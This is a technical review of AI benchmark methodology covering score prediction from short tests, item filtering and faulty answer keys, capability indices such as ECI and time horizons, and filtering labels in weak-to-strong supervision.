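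In most methods, the team collects the source models' results on every item of the full benchmark and uses them to choose a small set of items. It then runs the target on those items alone and infers its full score. Because the team needs only the target's average success rate over the benchmark, errors on single items can cancel out. They don't cancel if the target is stronger than all the source models and the errors mostly go in the same direction.

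### From a few items to a full score

Anchor Points (Vivek et al., 2024) groups items that the same source models tended to solve and keeps one item from each group. The target's result on that item counts for the whole group. Suppose three groups contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the items. If the target solves the items representing the two larger groups and fails the third, its estimated score is 80%.

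Another 2024 method, tinyBenchmarks, uses IRT. The team fits item difficulties and slopes to the source models' answers, then estimates the target's ability from the short test. The fitted curves give the target's chance of success on every item it hasn't attempted. If it has attempted n of N items,

estimated score = (n/N) × share solved on the short test + (1 − n/N) × average predicted chance on the other items.

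This estimate is called P-IRT, and a variant, GP-IRT, averages it with an estimate from clustering. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) reports that tinyBenchmarks used 100 items to predict scores to within 2%.

Regression doesn't require a theory of how models answer. The team knows each source model's full score and its results on the short test, so it can fit a weight for each item to predict the full score from those results. It then applies the same weights to the target model's short-test results to predict its full score.

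Regression now gives the best results for models similar to the source models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) selects items whose results are closely related to the full score but overlap little with each other. Its regression also accounts for which pairs of items a model solves. With 30 source models and a tenth of each benchmark's items, the regression's average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for GP-IRT, 2.8 for a plain average of random items and 3.8 for clustering.

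Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZipBench*, use only six source models and create artificial ones by combining the six models' answers through majority votes. They built shorter versions of more than 100 benchmarks, with average errors of 0.2 to 2 points. The improvement over random sampling varies. Their 446-item version of MMLU has an error of 1.7 points, while a random sample of that size would have an error of about 1.6 points for a model that scores 75%. Their half-length version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has an error of 0.3 points, compared with about 1.2 for a random half. The artificial models don't extend the range of ability, because an item that none of the six models solved stays unsolved in every vote.

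### Eleven methods, similar and stronger targets

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested whether such methods work on stronger models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using stored results from 83 to 448 models per benchmark. Eighteen of the benchmarks test language, knowledge or reasoning, and the other is ImageNet, a set of 50,000 images to classify. Each target model attempted only 50 items unless stated otherwise, and the researchers repeated each experiment 100 times.

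One experiment used a random three quarters of the models as source models and the rest as targets. The other used the weakest half as source models and the top 30% as targets. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
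| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Clustering, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Regression on clustered items | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
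| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Lasso (regression that selects its own items) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

For similar targets, regression on random items cut the error from 4.8 to 2.9 points. Searching through 10,000 random sets for the best one reduced the error only slightly more, to 2.7, so the method of inferring the score matters much more than the choice of items.

For stronger targets, the same regression had an error of 13.6 points with 50 items, about three times that of a plain average. With 200 items, the regression's error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell by more than half. Only AIPW had a lower error than the plain average at 50 items.

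### Why regression fails and IRT mostly doesn't

Two pairs of methods in the table differ mainly in how they infer the score. On random items, averaging gave an error of 4.6 points and regression gave 13.6. On clustered items, a weighted average gave 5.6 and regression gave 13.4. Most of the error in the regression methods must therefore come from the regression itself.

One cause is the items that no source model solved. All source models have the same result on such an item, so it can't help explain the differences in their full scores, and the ridge regression used here gives it a weight of zero. The predicted score therefore doesn't change when the target solves the item.

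For example, suppose every source model fails the same 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. Each source model's full score is then 70% of its score on the other 700 items, and the regression fits that relationship. A target model that solves 90% of the 700 and 60% of the 300 has a true score of 81%, but the regression predicts 63%, and running more items won't correct the error.

Regression also pulls predictions towards the source models' average. Suppose the source models' true scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a 50-item test adds about 7 points of noise. A source model with an unusually high result was probably lucky, so the best prediction moves only about 0.68 points from the average for every point that the short-test score is from it. If a much stronger model scores 80% on the short test, the regression predicts 67%, even though the model may not have been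 lucky. A longer test reduces this problem, but the regression's error hardly fell with 200 items, so noise was probably not the main cause of the error.

IRT estimates the target's ability from its own answers, so the estimate can be higher than any source model's ability. As ability rises, the predicted chance of success rises towards 100% on every item with a positive slope, including items that no source model solved. The method may misjudge how fast that chance rises on those unsolved items, because their difficulty can't be judged from failures alone. This probably explains why P-IRT's error was still 3.0 points with 200 items, one point higher than the plain average's error.

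Clustering with a weighted average also relies on the target's own answers, but it can give a few of them too much weight. Items that no source model solved have identical results, so they tend to fall into the same group. If they make up 20% of the benchmark and one item represents them all, whether the target solves that item changes its estimated score by 20 points.

This may be why clustering did worse when Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test on seven benchmarks. They had only 30 source models, so more items would have had identical results across them. With source models from the weakest half and targets from the top 30%, clustering had an average error of 9.0 points. Their own regression method, which did best when the source and target models were similar, had an error of 10.5. GP-IRT had an error of 3.7, the plain average 3.1 and AIPW 2.9.

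Regression can fail without a large gap in ability. When Bowyer and colleagues drew source models from the weakest 70%, so that the strongest possible source was just below the weakest target, their method's error was 7.6 points. They advise against short tests of this kind for models much better or worse than the source models, and recommend them for comparing checkpoints or variants during development. Even then, the newest checkpoint may be stronger than every source model.

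### Correcting a prediction with random items

AIPW was already an established statistical method when Zhang and colleagues applied it to short tests. The team runs the target on a random sample of items. It then fits a formula that predicts the target's result on an item from the source models' results on the same item, and applies the formula to the whole benchmark. Finally, it corrects the average prediction by the average error on the items the target attempted:

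estimated score = average of ŝ over all N items + average of (s − ŝ) over the n items run,

where s is the target's actual result on an item (1 or 0) and ŝ is the predicted one.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the target attempts 50 at random. The formula predicts an average of 62% over all 1,000 items and 58% over those 50. The target solves 70% of the 50, which is 12 points more than predicted. Adding those 12 points to the 62% predicted for the full benchmark gives an estimated score of 74%. A plain average would have given 70%, but the source models' results suggest that the 50 items were slightly harder than the benchmark as a whole.

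If every prediction were 20 points lower, the estimate would be 42 + (70 − 38), which is still 74%. AIPW therefore needs only the differences between items' predicted success rates to be right. If the formula predicted 30% for every item, the estimate would be 30 + (70 − 30), or 70%, the same as the plain average.

The method still works with a poor predictor because, as the random sample grows, the average error on it approaches the average error on the whole benchmark, so the correction removes whatever bias the predictions have. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent. With a small sample, the estimate can still be off, partly because the method uses the same items to fit the formula and to measure its error.

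AIPW helps more when predicted and actual results are more strongly correlated across items. If the sample is a small part of the benchmark, AIPW can reduce the variance of the estimate by up to ρ², where ρ is that correlation. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore reduce the variance by up to 25% and the typical error by up to 13%, while a correlation of 0.7 can reduce the error by up to 29%. In the experiment, the error fell by an average of 12.6% for stronger targets and 30.4% for similar ones, so the correlations were probably close to 0.5 and 0.7. Weak models' results therefore contained some information about which items a stronger model would solve, but not enough to save many rollouts. With a correlation of 0.5, testing 50 items with AIPW gives at best about the same precision as testing 67 without it.

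Zhang and colleagues conclude that a plain average of twice as many random items beats every other method, even for similar models. Their overall averages support this for stronger targets, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 with AIPW on 50 items. The averages don't support it for 50-item tests of similar models, where the error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.9 with regression on 50 items.

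For a large benchmark, the simplest solution may therefore be a longer random sample. About 700 random items give a margin of error of 3 points for a model that scores 80%. That saves 95% of the rollouts on MMLU, but a benchmark with 500 items is too small for this. AIPW is worth adding wherever the source models' results are already stored, because the calculation takes almost no time. With 50 items, neither method can reliably rank two models with nearly equal scores, because the methods' typical errors are around 4 points.

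### Choosing source models similar to the target

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether errors were larger for targets that resembled the source models less. They measured similarity to each source model as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

and averaged it over the source models. Two models agree on an item if both solve it or both fail it. The expected agreement is what their overall scores would produce if their successes were unrelated. For nearly all methods except the plain average, lower similarity went with larger errors, after adjusting for the fact that scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate. Regression on random items had a correlation below −0.2 between similarity and error on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

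AIPW showed the same pattern. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than the plain average with 100, but a higher error for the targets least like the source models.

This measure, like a correlation between right-or-wrong answers, falls when two models differ in ability, even if the items have the same order of difficulty for both. Low similarity is therefore a warning that an estimate may be wrong, but it doesn't show why.

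A team could try to reduce the error by choosing source models that resemble each target. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first run the target on ten items and find the source models with the most similar results. They then use only those models to choose the remaining items for a 20- to 40-item test. Across five benchmarks, the average error was 31% lower than with the best of three other methods.

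The models were divided into sources and targets at random, so the method wasn't tested on targets stronger than every source. It was tested on an unfamiliar model family. With Llama models as targets on GSM8K, its average error was 2.2 points when the sources included other Llama models and 3.1 points when they didn't, while GP-IRT's error rose from 3.8 to 6.4 points. If a target stronger than every source solved all ten initial items, the sources most similar to it would probably be the strongest ones available. Relying on those would reduce the difference in ability between sources and target but not eliminate it.

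Helm and colleagues compare what models write, not just whether they are right. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, then place models on a map so that those with similar responses are close together. A linear formula predicts a model's score from its position. In every test, they excluded the target model's whole family from the source models.

This helped most when the test had very few items. On 16 questions from MedQA, the average error was 6.6 points, compared with 8.7 for the plain average. On 64 problems from MATH, the error was 7.0 points, much worse than the plain average's 3.9. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the plain average as the test gets longer, only reduced the MATH error to 6.1 points.

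Helm and colleagues didn't test targets stronger than all the source models either, and they acknowledge that their predictions may be less accurate for such targets. Their proof that, with enough source models, predicting a target's score from its nearest neighbour on the map beats scoring it on a few items assumes that a large enough collection will include models close to any target. That assumption doesn't hold for a model stronger than any before it. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to source models that attempted different items, by comparing responses to similar questions. This makes more stored results usable but doesn't add stronger source models.

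Testing predictions in the order models were released is closer to a developer's situation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on a few others. For each of 27 newly released models, it used five of the model's own scores and data from before the release. The median error was an encouraging 4.83 points. But a new release isn't always stronger than earlier models, and running five full benchmarks can take far more computation than running 50 items.

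### Adaptive testing

The methods above usually fix the short test's items before the target model starts, or after it has answered a few initial items. An adaptive test chooses each item based on the answers so far. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the target's ability after each answer, and then picks an item the target should solve about half the time. Such items provide the most information about ability when all items have equal slopes. The test stops when the estimate is precise enough, and the IRT curves convert the estimated ability into a predicted score on the full test.

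This can save many rollouts when most of a benchmark is too easy. Under the Rasch model, one item that the target solves half the time gives about as much information about its ability as five items that it solves 95% of the time.

Recent adaptive methods differ greatly in how many source models they use. Huang and colleagues list 102 for Fluid Benchmarking and at least 3,467 for ATLAS. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* uses fewer source models than either to fit an IRT model with several abilities. After 16 adaptively chosen items, its method predicted models' scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 points. However, the models were split at random into sources and targets, so the targets were seldom stronger than all the sources.

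Adaptive testing is particularly prone to error with stronger targets because their successes move the test to the hardest items, where difficulty estimates from the source models' answers are least reliable. Suppose the test reaches items whose estimated difficulty is 2 logits but whose actual difficulty for strong models is 1 logit. A target with an ability of 2 will solve 73% of them, and the test will estimate its ability as 3. The predicted pass rate on items of difficulty 0 will then be 95% instead of 88%. If the target solves every item, the test gives only a lower limit on its ability.

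Choosing items by their estimated slopes adds another error, because the steepest estimates are often too high, as they were on AdvBench. An adaptive test that selects items with steep estimated slopes will therefore seem more precise than it is.

The target's answers to an adaptive test can't correct these errors the way AIPW does, because the items aren't a random sample of the benchmark. A team can add some random items to make the correction possible. Suppose the adaptive test predicts a score of 85% on the whole benchmark and 83% on 50 random items, but the target solves only 74% of those 50. The AIPW formula then lowers the estimate by the 9-point gap, from 85% to 76%. The estimate still has the sampling error of a 50-item test, but it no longer depends on difficulties measured on weaker models being right for the stronger one.

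## Building harder tests and keeping one scale as models improve

Once models solve nearly every item on a test, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and developers need harder items. They often collect many candidates, run current models on them and keep the ones the models fail. Those items tend to be harder than the rest, so the method gets the order of difficulty roughly right. But it exaggerates how hard they are, which makes the next model's success rate difficult to predict. It also leaves many faulty items among the unsolved ones.

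Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, is a well-known hard test of 2,500 expert-written questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This filtering largely explains why the first published scores were so low.

### Chance failures

Suppose a model passes half of the candidate items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A developer runs the model once and keeps only the items it fails, so its score on those items is 0% for that run. On a second run, the model will pass 18% of the kept items on average, because it has a 90% chance of passing a tenth of them and a 10% chance of passing the rest.

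| Rule for keeping an item | Share of items kept | Pass rate on new attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 50% |
| Failed on one attempt | 50% | 18% |
| Failed at least once in four attempts | 67% | 30% |
| Failed on all four attempts | 33% | 10% |

Requiring four failures removes nearly all the easy items. Even then the model passes 10%, because its pass rate on the hard items was never zero. A forecaster who starts a trend line at 0% would count the first 10 or 18 points as progress even though the model has not improved. Developers can avoid this by discarding the answers they used for selection and running the models again to get a baseline.

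Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used a much looser rule. They wanted questions that are easy for people but still trip up models, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026 they ran five models four times each on every candidate question, and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They used the questions they kept as seeds to build 544 questions, in families of four close variants.

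On the finished exam, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. These high scores are unsurprising given the selection rule, because a question that each of the five panel models answers correctly 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of producing at least one error in 20 answers. On other questions, the only errors may have come from a small panel model such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

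The exam still separates models by consistency, which is its purpose. When models had to answer every repeat and every variant correctly, the five best averaged 85.8%, and one of the smaller models scored 18.6%.

### Questions aimed at particular models

In the example above, suppose a second model also passes half of the candidate items 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, but which items are easy for it is unrelated to which are easy for the first model. On the items the first model failed once, the second model will pass 50% and the first model 18%. The new test would therefore show a 32-point gap between two equally able models.

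Models often agree only partly on which items are hard. In Tuck and Verma's puzzles, difficulty for one model had an average correlation of 0.457 with difficulty for another. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the hardest tenth of items for one model are about 1.75 standard deviations harder than average for it, but only 0.8 for the other. A test built from one model's failures will therefore be much easier for the next model, even if that model is no better overall.

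Using several models to select items helps, but how much depends on the selection rule. Humanity's Last Exam kept only items that every model failed, which selects for difficulty the models share. That difficulty should carry over to stronger models better than the quirks of individual models, which a test picks up if it keeps items that even one model fails.

Failures are also concentrated in whatever skill current models lack. On Humanity's First Exam, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text. A new model that improved only in vision could answer most of the remaining questions.

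### Wrong answer keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail also keeps questions whose reference answer is wrong, because a model that solves one of these is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of candidate questions have a wrong reference answer and the models solve 80% of the rest. After the solved questions are removed, 13% of the remaining ones have a wrong reference answer. If the models solve 95% instead, the figure is 38%. The share of faulty questions therefore grows as the models used for filtering improve, unless someone checks the reference answers.

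*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. The sample contained only text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ elsewhere in the exam. If a whole test had this error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%, and a company that had promised extra safeguards once a model reached 90% would never have to introduce them.

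### Telling faulty items from hard ones

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* finds faulty items from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Under the Rasch model, models that solve one item are more likely to solve any other, so every pair of items should correlate positively. The paper averages each item's correlations with all the others, and human experts review the items with the lowest averages.

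The experts checked 50 flagged items on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. For comparison, an earlier revision of GSM8K had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so 50 picked at random would include four or five invalid ones. The expert who reviewed GSM8K found another 16 that the revision had missed. Some flaws were in the scoring rather than the question; for example, the scoring for one item accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

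Faults like these can make a strong model rank low. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original GSM8K but second on the revised version.

The paper recommends using the method with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, including large models, because detection improved as the pool included more models, more varied models and larger ones. Large models probably help because a wrong answer key is only noticeable when some models answer the question correctly.

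Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, deal more directly with the difference between a hard item and a wrong key. They use the four-parameter model,

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where c is the chance of success for a very weak model and d the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. They fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and compare how well the two curves explain the answers. On a hard but sound multiple-choice question, weak models guess and the strongest begin to succeed, so the first curve fits better. On a question with a wrong key, weak models sometimes match the key by luck and strong models stop matching it, so the second curve fits better. Both questions can have the same low average pass rate.

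They applied this method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% were judged mislabelled. These verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, and not from human experts. Selecting items on which the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key gave 91.5%, so a team can get most of the benefit without the statistical method.

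A model's success on items with wrong answer keys is a reason to distrust its high score. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training.

Neither method works on items that every model fails, because scores that don't vary can't be correlated with anything or used to fit a curve. Land and Bikel removed the items on which all their generative models gave the same answer, and they regard unanimous disagreement with the key as a warning sign. That seems right when the models all give the same alternative answer. If their wrong answers differ, the item is more likely to be hard. A shared misconception would also make the models agree, so an expert still has to check the item.

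In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items on all three runs. The paper treats failures shared across model families as evidence of common limits. That is reasonable for many of the items, but the failures alone don't rule out faulty answer keys. The models might also solve some of these items on further runs. If all eight had the same pass rate on an item, 24 failures in a row would be compatible with a rate of up to about 12%.

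Problems with published tests seem to be common. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had reviewed eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information to judge.

### Gaps in the range of difficulty

A test with correct answer keys can still have items that are poorly spread across the range of difficulty. Sun and colleagues rescaled the difficulties in each of their 25 benchmarks to run from 0 to 1, then measured how far the items would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. The distance was at least a tenth of the range on ten benchmarks, and eight benchmarks had a single gap at least that wide. On AIME24, which has only 30 problems, the five widest gaps cover half the range. HumanEval has 164 tasks and still has a gap covering 16.5% of the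 range.

An even spread of difficulties is only a neutral default, as the paper says, and a team that cares mainly about hard tasks should want more of them. The paper also proves that if a model improves only on difficulties inside a gap, no number of repeated attempts is guaranteed to reveal the improvement. This worst case cannot occur under the Rasch model, where a gain in ability raises the odds of success by the same factor on every item. A more common problem is that the ability estimate is less precise for a model whose ability falls inside the gap.

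The scale stops at the hardest item on each test, which is a more serious omission as models improve. A benchmark's items can be spread evenly across that scale and still include none that the next model would fail.

To fill gaps in the difficulty scale, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items, then estimated each new version's difficulty while keeping the source models' abilities fixed. Suppose a model with ability 0 solves a new item in one of eight attempts, and a model with ability 2 solves it in five of eight. A difficulty of about 1.6 predicts six successes in total, so the item is placed at 1.6 on the existing scale and nothing else changes. Adding three such items reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The method cannot place an item that every source model fails.

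### Anchor items with fixed difficulties

If a team keeps some old items and never changes their difficulties, it can use each new model's answers to them to estimate that model's ability on the old scale. It can then use the new models to calibrate new items.

Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, tested this on collections of benchmarks that grow over time. They fitted a statistical model with several abilities to the first dataset and chose a varied set of its items as anchors. Whenever they added a dataset, they estimated its items' parameters while keeping those of all earlier anchors fixed, then chose new anchors from it. A new model then only had to answer the anchor items.

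With 100 anchors per dataset, the method predicted full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points. On a collection of six datasets, its ranking of the models correlated at 0.94 with the true ranking, compared with 0.91 for the same number of random items. With 200 items, the correlations were 0.97 for the method and 0.96 for random items. Refitting all the parameters each time gave the same 0.94 and 0.97, so keeping the old parameters fixed barely reduced accuracy, and it kept old and new results comparable. Choosing the items with the steepest slopes as anchors worked much worse than choosing a varied set. The method needed about 100 reference models to be reliable on this collection.

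Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order. Their results show that errors don't build up as a collection grows, but not that the scale holds as models get stronger.

Models of intermediate ability connect the top of the scale to the rest. If each generation is 3 logits more able than the last, the second passes 95% of the items suited to the first and 5% of those suited to the third. Where the hardest items and strongest models fall on the scale depends on the second generation's few failures on the easier items and few successes on the harder ones. Companies withdraw old models, so a team that hasn't stored the middle generation's answers may be unable to rebuild the link.

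Fixed difficulties also preserve mistakes. Suppose the anchors leak into training data and become 1 logit easier for every new model. Those models will seem 1 logit more able than they are. Items calibrated on their answers will get difficulties that are 1 logit too high, so later models that solve those items will also seem too able, even if they never saw the leaked anchors. Every later model will then reach a capability threshold on this scale too early. If only some anchors leak, they will become easier relative to the others, and the team can drop them. A leak that affects all anchors equally looks just like progress, so the team also needs some items it has never published.

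### Joining whole benchmarks into one index

A developer can also treat each benchmark as one large item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The method estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It fits these values with the two-parameter model, using the score on a benchmark in place of the chance of success on an item.

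No model needs to have taken every benchmark, as long as the results overlap enough to connect them. According to Epoch AI, the benchmarks range from GSM8K and HellaSwag, which are easy for current models, to Humanity's Last Exam. Two models fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the current version of the index, which uses a Bayesian fit to give better-founded margins of error.

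By October 2026, the leading models were more than 15 points above GPT-5 on the index. These models all score close to 100% on old benchmarks, so those benchmarks can't measure the differences between them. Scores at the top of the index therefore depend on the few benchmarks that the best models partly solve, and on the models whose results connect those benchmarks to easier ones.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that builds a simplified version of the index, shows that ECI estimates become much less precise as benchmark scores approach 100%. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The author warns against taking the exact curves seriously, especially near the ends.

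Wrong answer keys cause the largest errors in the same region. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and a model solves 95% of the questions with correct keys. It will score 85.5%, which corresponds to about 170 on that curve instead of 176. The two models that fix the scale were released about 14 months apart and differ by 20 points. At that pace, a 6-point error shifts a forecast by about four months, and a model could pass a threshold of 175 without anyone noticing.

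Scores on a joint index can also change after publication. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a note by Jaeho Lee, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart put the same model at 166. New results or a revised fit could explain the change. Anyone who writes an ECI score into a policy should say which version of the index it refers to.

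*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks what AI costs after adjusting for quality, fits ten well-covered benchmarks first and then fixes their parameters, so that newer benchmarks with few results can't change the scale that connects older models to newer ones. However, the fixed benchmarks will eventually become too easy, and the top of the scale will then depend on the benchmarks with few results. The paper also pulls its least certain capability estimates towards the average of models that entered the market at about the same time. This is sensible for a price index, but it would hide a sudden jump in capability by a new model with few results.

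Partial results can help measure the difficulty of tasks that no agent passes. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, puts agents and tasks on one scale, with 10 points per logit. An agent passes a task by beating a human reference solution. Besides passes and failures, the fit uses which of a task's separate measures the agent won on and how far its final score was from the reference. Two tasks that no agent passes can therefore get different difficulty estimates if agents came much closer to passing one than the other. This assumes that near misses turn into passes at a similar rate on all tasks, which may not hold if the last step needs an idea that no agent has had.

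Another weakness of using a single number as a threshold is that capabilities don't rise together. In Lee's note, GPT-6 Astra had an overall ECI of 166, but scored 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering, compared with Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering. A rule triggered by an overall score of 165 would have covered Astra but missed Fable 5.1, which was better at software engineering. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

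### Human completion time

All the scales so far get their difficulties from models. An alternative is to time skilled people on each task and use that as its difficulty. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure of this kind in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h the model's horizon, the fitted curve is

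P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where k is how many logits the model loses each time the task doubles in length. This is the two-parameter model with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

Measuring difficulty by human completion time keeps the top of the scale fixed. A task that takes an expert 40 hours has a position on the scale even if no model has ever solved it, and that position doesn't change when models improve or old ones become unavailable. But completion times may predict difficulty for models as poorly as human ratings often do, because some long tasks are repetitive and easy for models, while some short ones depend on seeing something that models miss. Timing people on very long tasks is also expensive, so the top of the scale is likely to be based on few tasks and few people.

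Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon has to be extrapolated. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and the model completes 80% of them, its horizon is 42 hours when k is 1 and 79 hours when k is 0.6. Both values of k may fit the test results about equally well, and a threshold of 60 hours would lie between the two estimates.

Faulty tasks also distort the result. If a tenth of the 16-hour tasks are impossible because of a broken environment or a wrong check, the model is completing 89% of the valid ones. With k at 1, its horizon should be 68 hours instead of 42. If horizons double every six months, a forecast based on the lower figure would predict each milestone about four months too late.

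The ECI uses METR's results as inputs, so time horizons are not a fully independent check on it. A team can still compare how long tasks take humans with the difficulty it has estimated from models' answers. If the two rise together on tasks that models sometimes solve, human time is a reasonable guide to how unsolved tasks in the same field rank in difficulty.

The comparison only works if the team chose the tasks without looking at which ones models fail. Suppose the team replaces every one-hour task that current models solve with one they don't. The human times stay the same, but the one-hour tasks are now unusually hard for models, and every model's horizon will come out too short.

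## Deciding which tasks a weaker supervisor can label

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling tasks for it to train on. A team trains the weak model on tasks with known answers and has it label new ones. The weak model produces no correct labels for tasks it never solves. The team drops or down-weights the labels it judges unreliable, then trains the strong model on those that remain. For this filtering, the team needs to know at what difficulty the weak model's labels become unreliable, as well as which tasks are harder than others.

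Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They called the weak model the supervisor and the strong one the student, and found that the student can outperform its supervisor. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. The usual measure is

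performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on true labels. The measure varies widely between tasks. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, so the student recovered 46% of the gap. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the same pair recovered 4%.

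Burns and colleagues' explanation was that the strong model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the weak labels mainly draw it out. Later theories add that the student may have more capacity or stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages fitting noise), or may stop training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposes a mechanism for a student with none of these advantages, when both models fit the same kind of linear regression.

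Burns and colleagues also proposed a way for the student to overrule its supervisor. For a question with two possible answers, the student trains towards

(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer,

where the student's own answer counts as 1 or 0 and α is usually 0.5. If the supervisor gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and the student judges it false, the training target is 0.35, so the student moves towards "false". This helps only if the student is right when the two disagree. In Lang and colleagues' tests with GPT-2 as supervisor, it raised the student's score on SciQ to 82.2%. On BoolQ it lowered the score to 62.2%, below the supervisor's own 64.9%.

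### A thousand tasks in four groups

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 tasks and says which ones it finds easy.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor calls the task easy | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Supervisor calls the task hard | 160 | 240 | 400 |

If the student trains on all the tasks, 30% of its training labels are wrong. Dropping the tasks that the supervisor rates as hard reduces this to 10%, but also removes 160 correct labels.

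The 60 tasks that the supervisor rates as easy but labels incorrectly are the dangerous ones, because they pass the filter. If these errors are random, they have no pattern for the student to learn, so it learns mostly from the 540 correct labels. But if the supervisor consistently fails to convert units, the student may learn the same mistake.

Filtering also changes which tasks the student sees. Suppose the student already solves 700 of the 1,000 tasks reliably and could learn something from the other 300, but the supervisor calls 250 of those 300 hard. After filtering, only 50 of the remaining 600 tasks are useful to the student, or 8% instead of 30%. If 30 of the 60 wrong labels fall on those 50 tasks, then 60% of the labels on useful tasks are wrong. A spot check of 100 kept labels would find about ten errors, and the team would probably conclude that the filter was working.

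### Restoring the hard tasks that a filter removes

A common filter keeps only the questions that the supervisor answers consistently. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers from the supervisor for each maths question and kept the question only if enough of them agreed. Stricter thresholds made the labels more accurate but left easier questions. The average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. The student's accuracy improved at first as the threshold rose, then declined.

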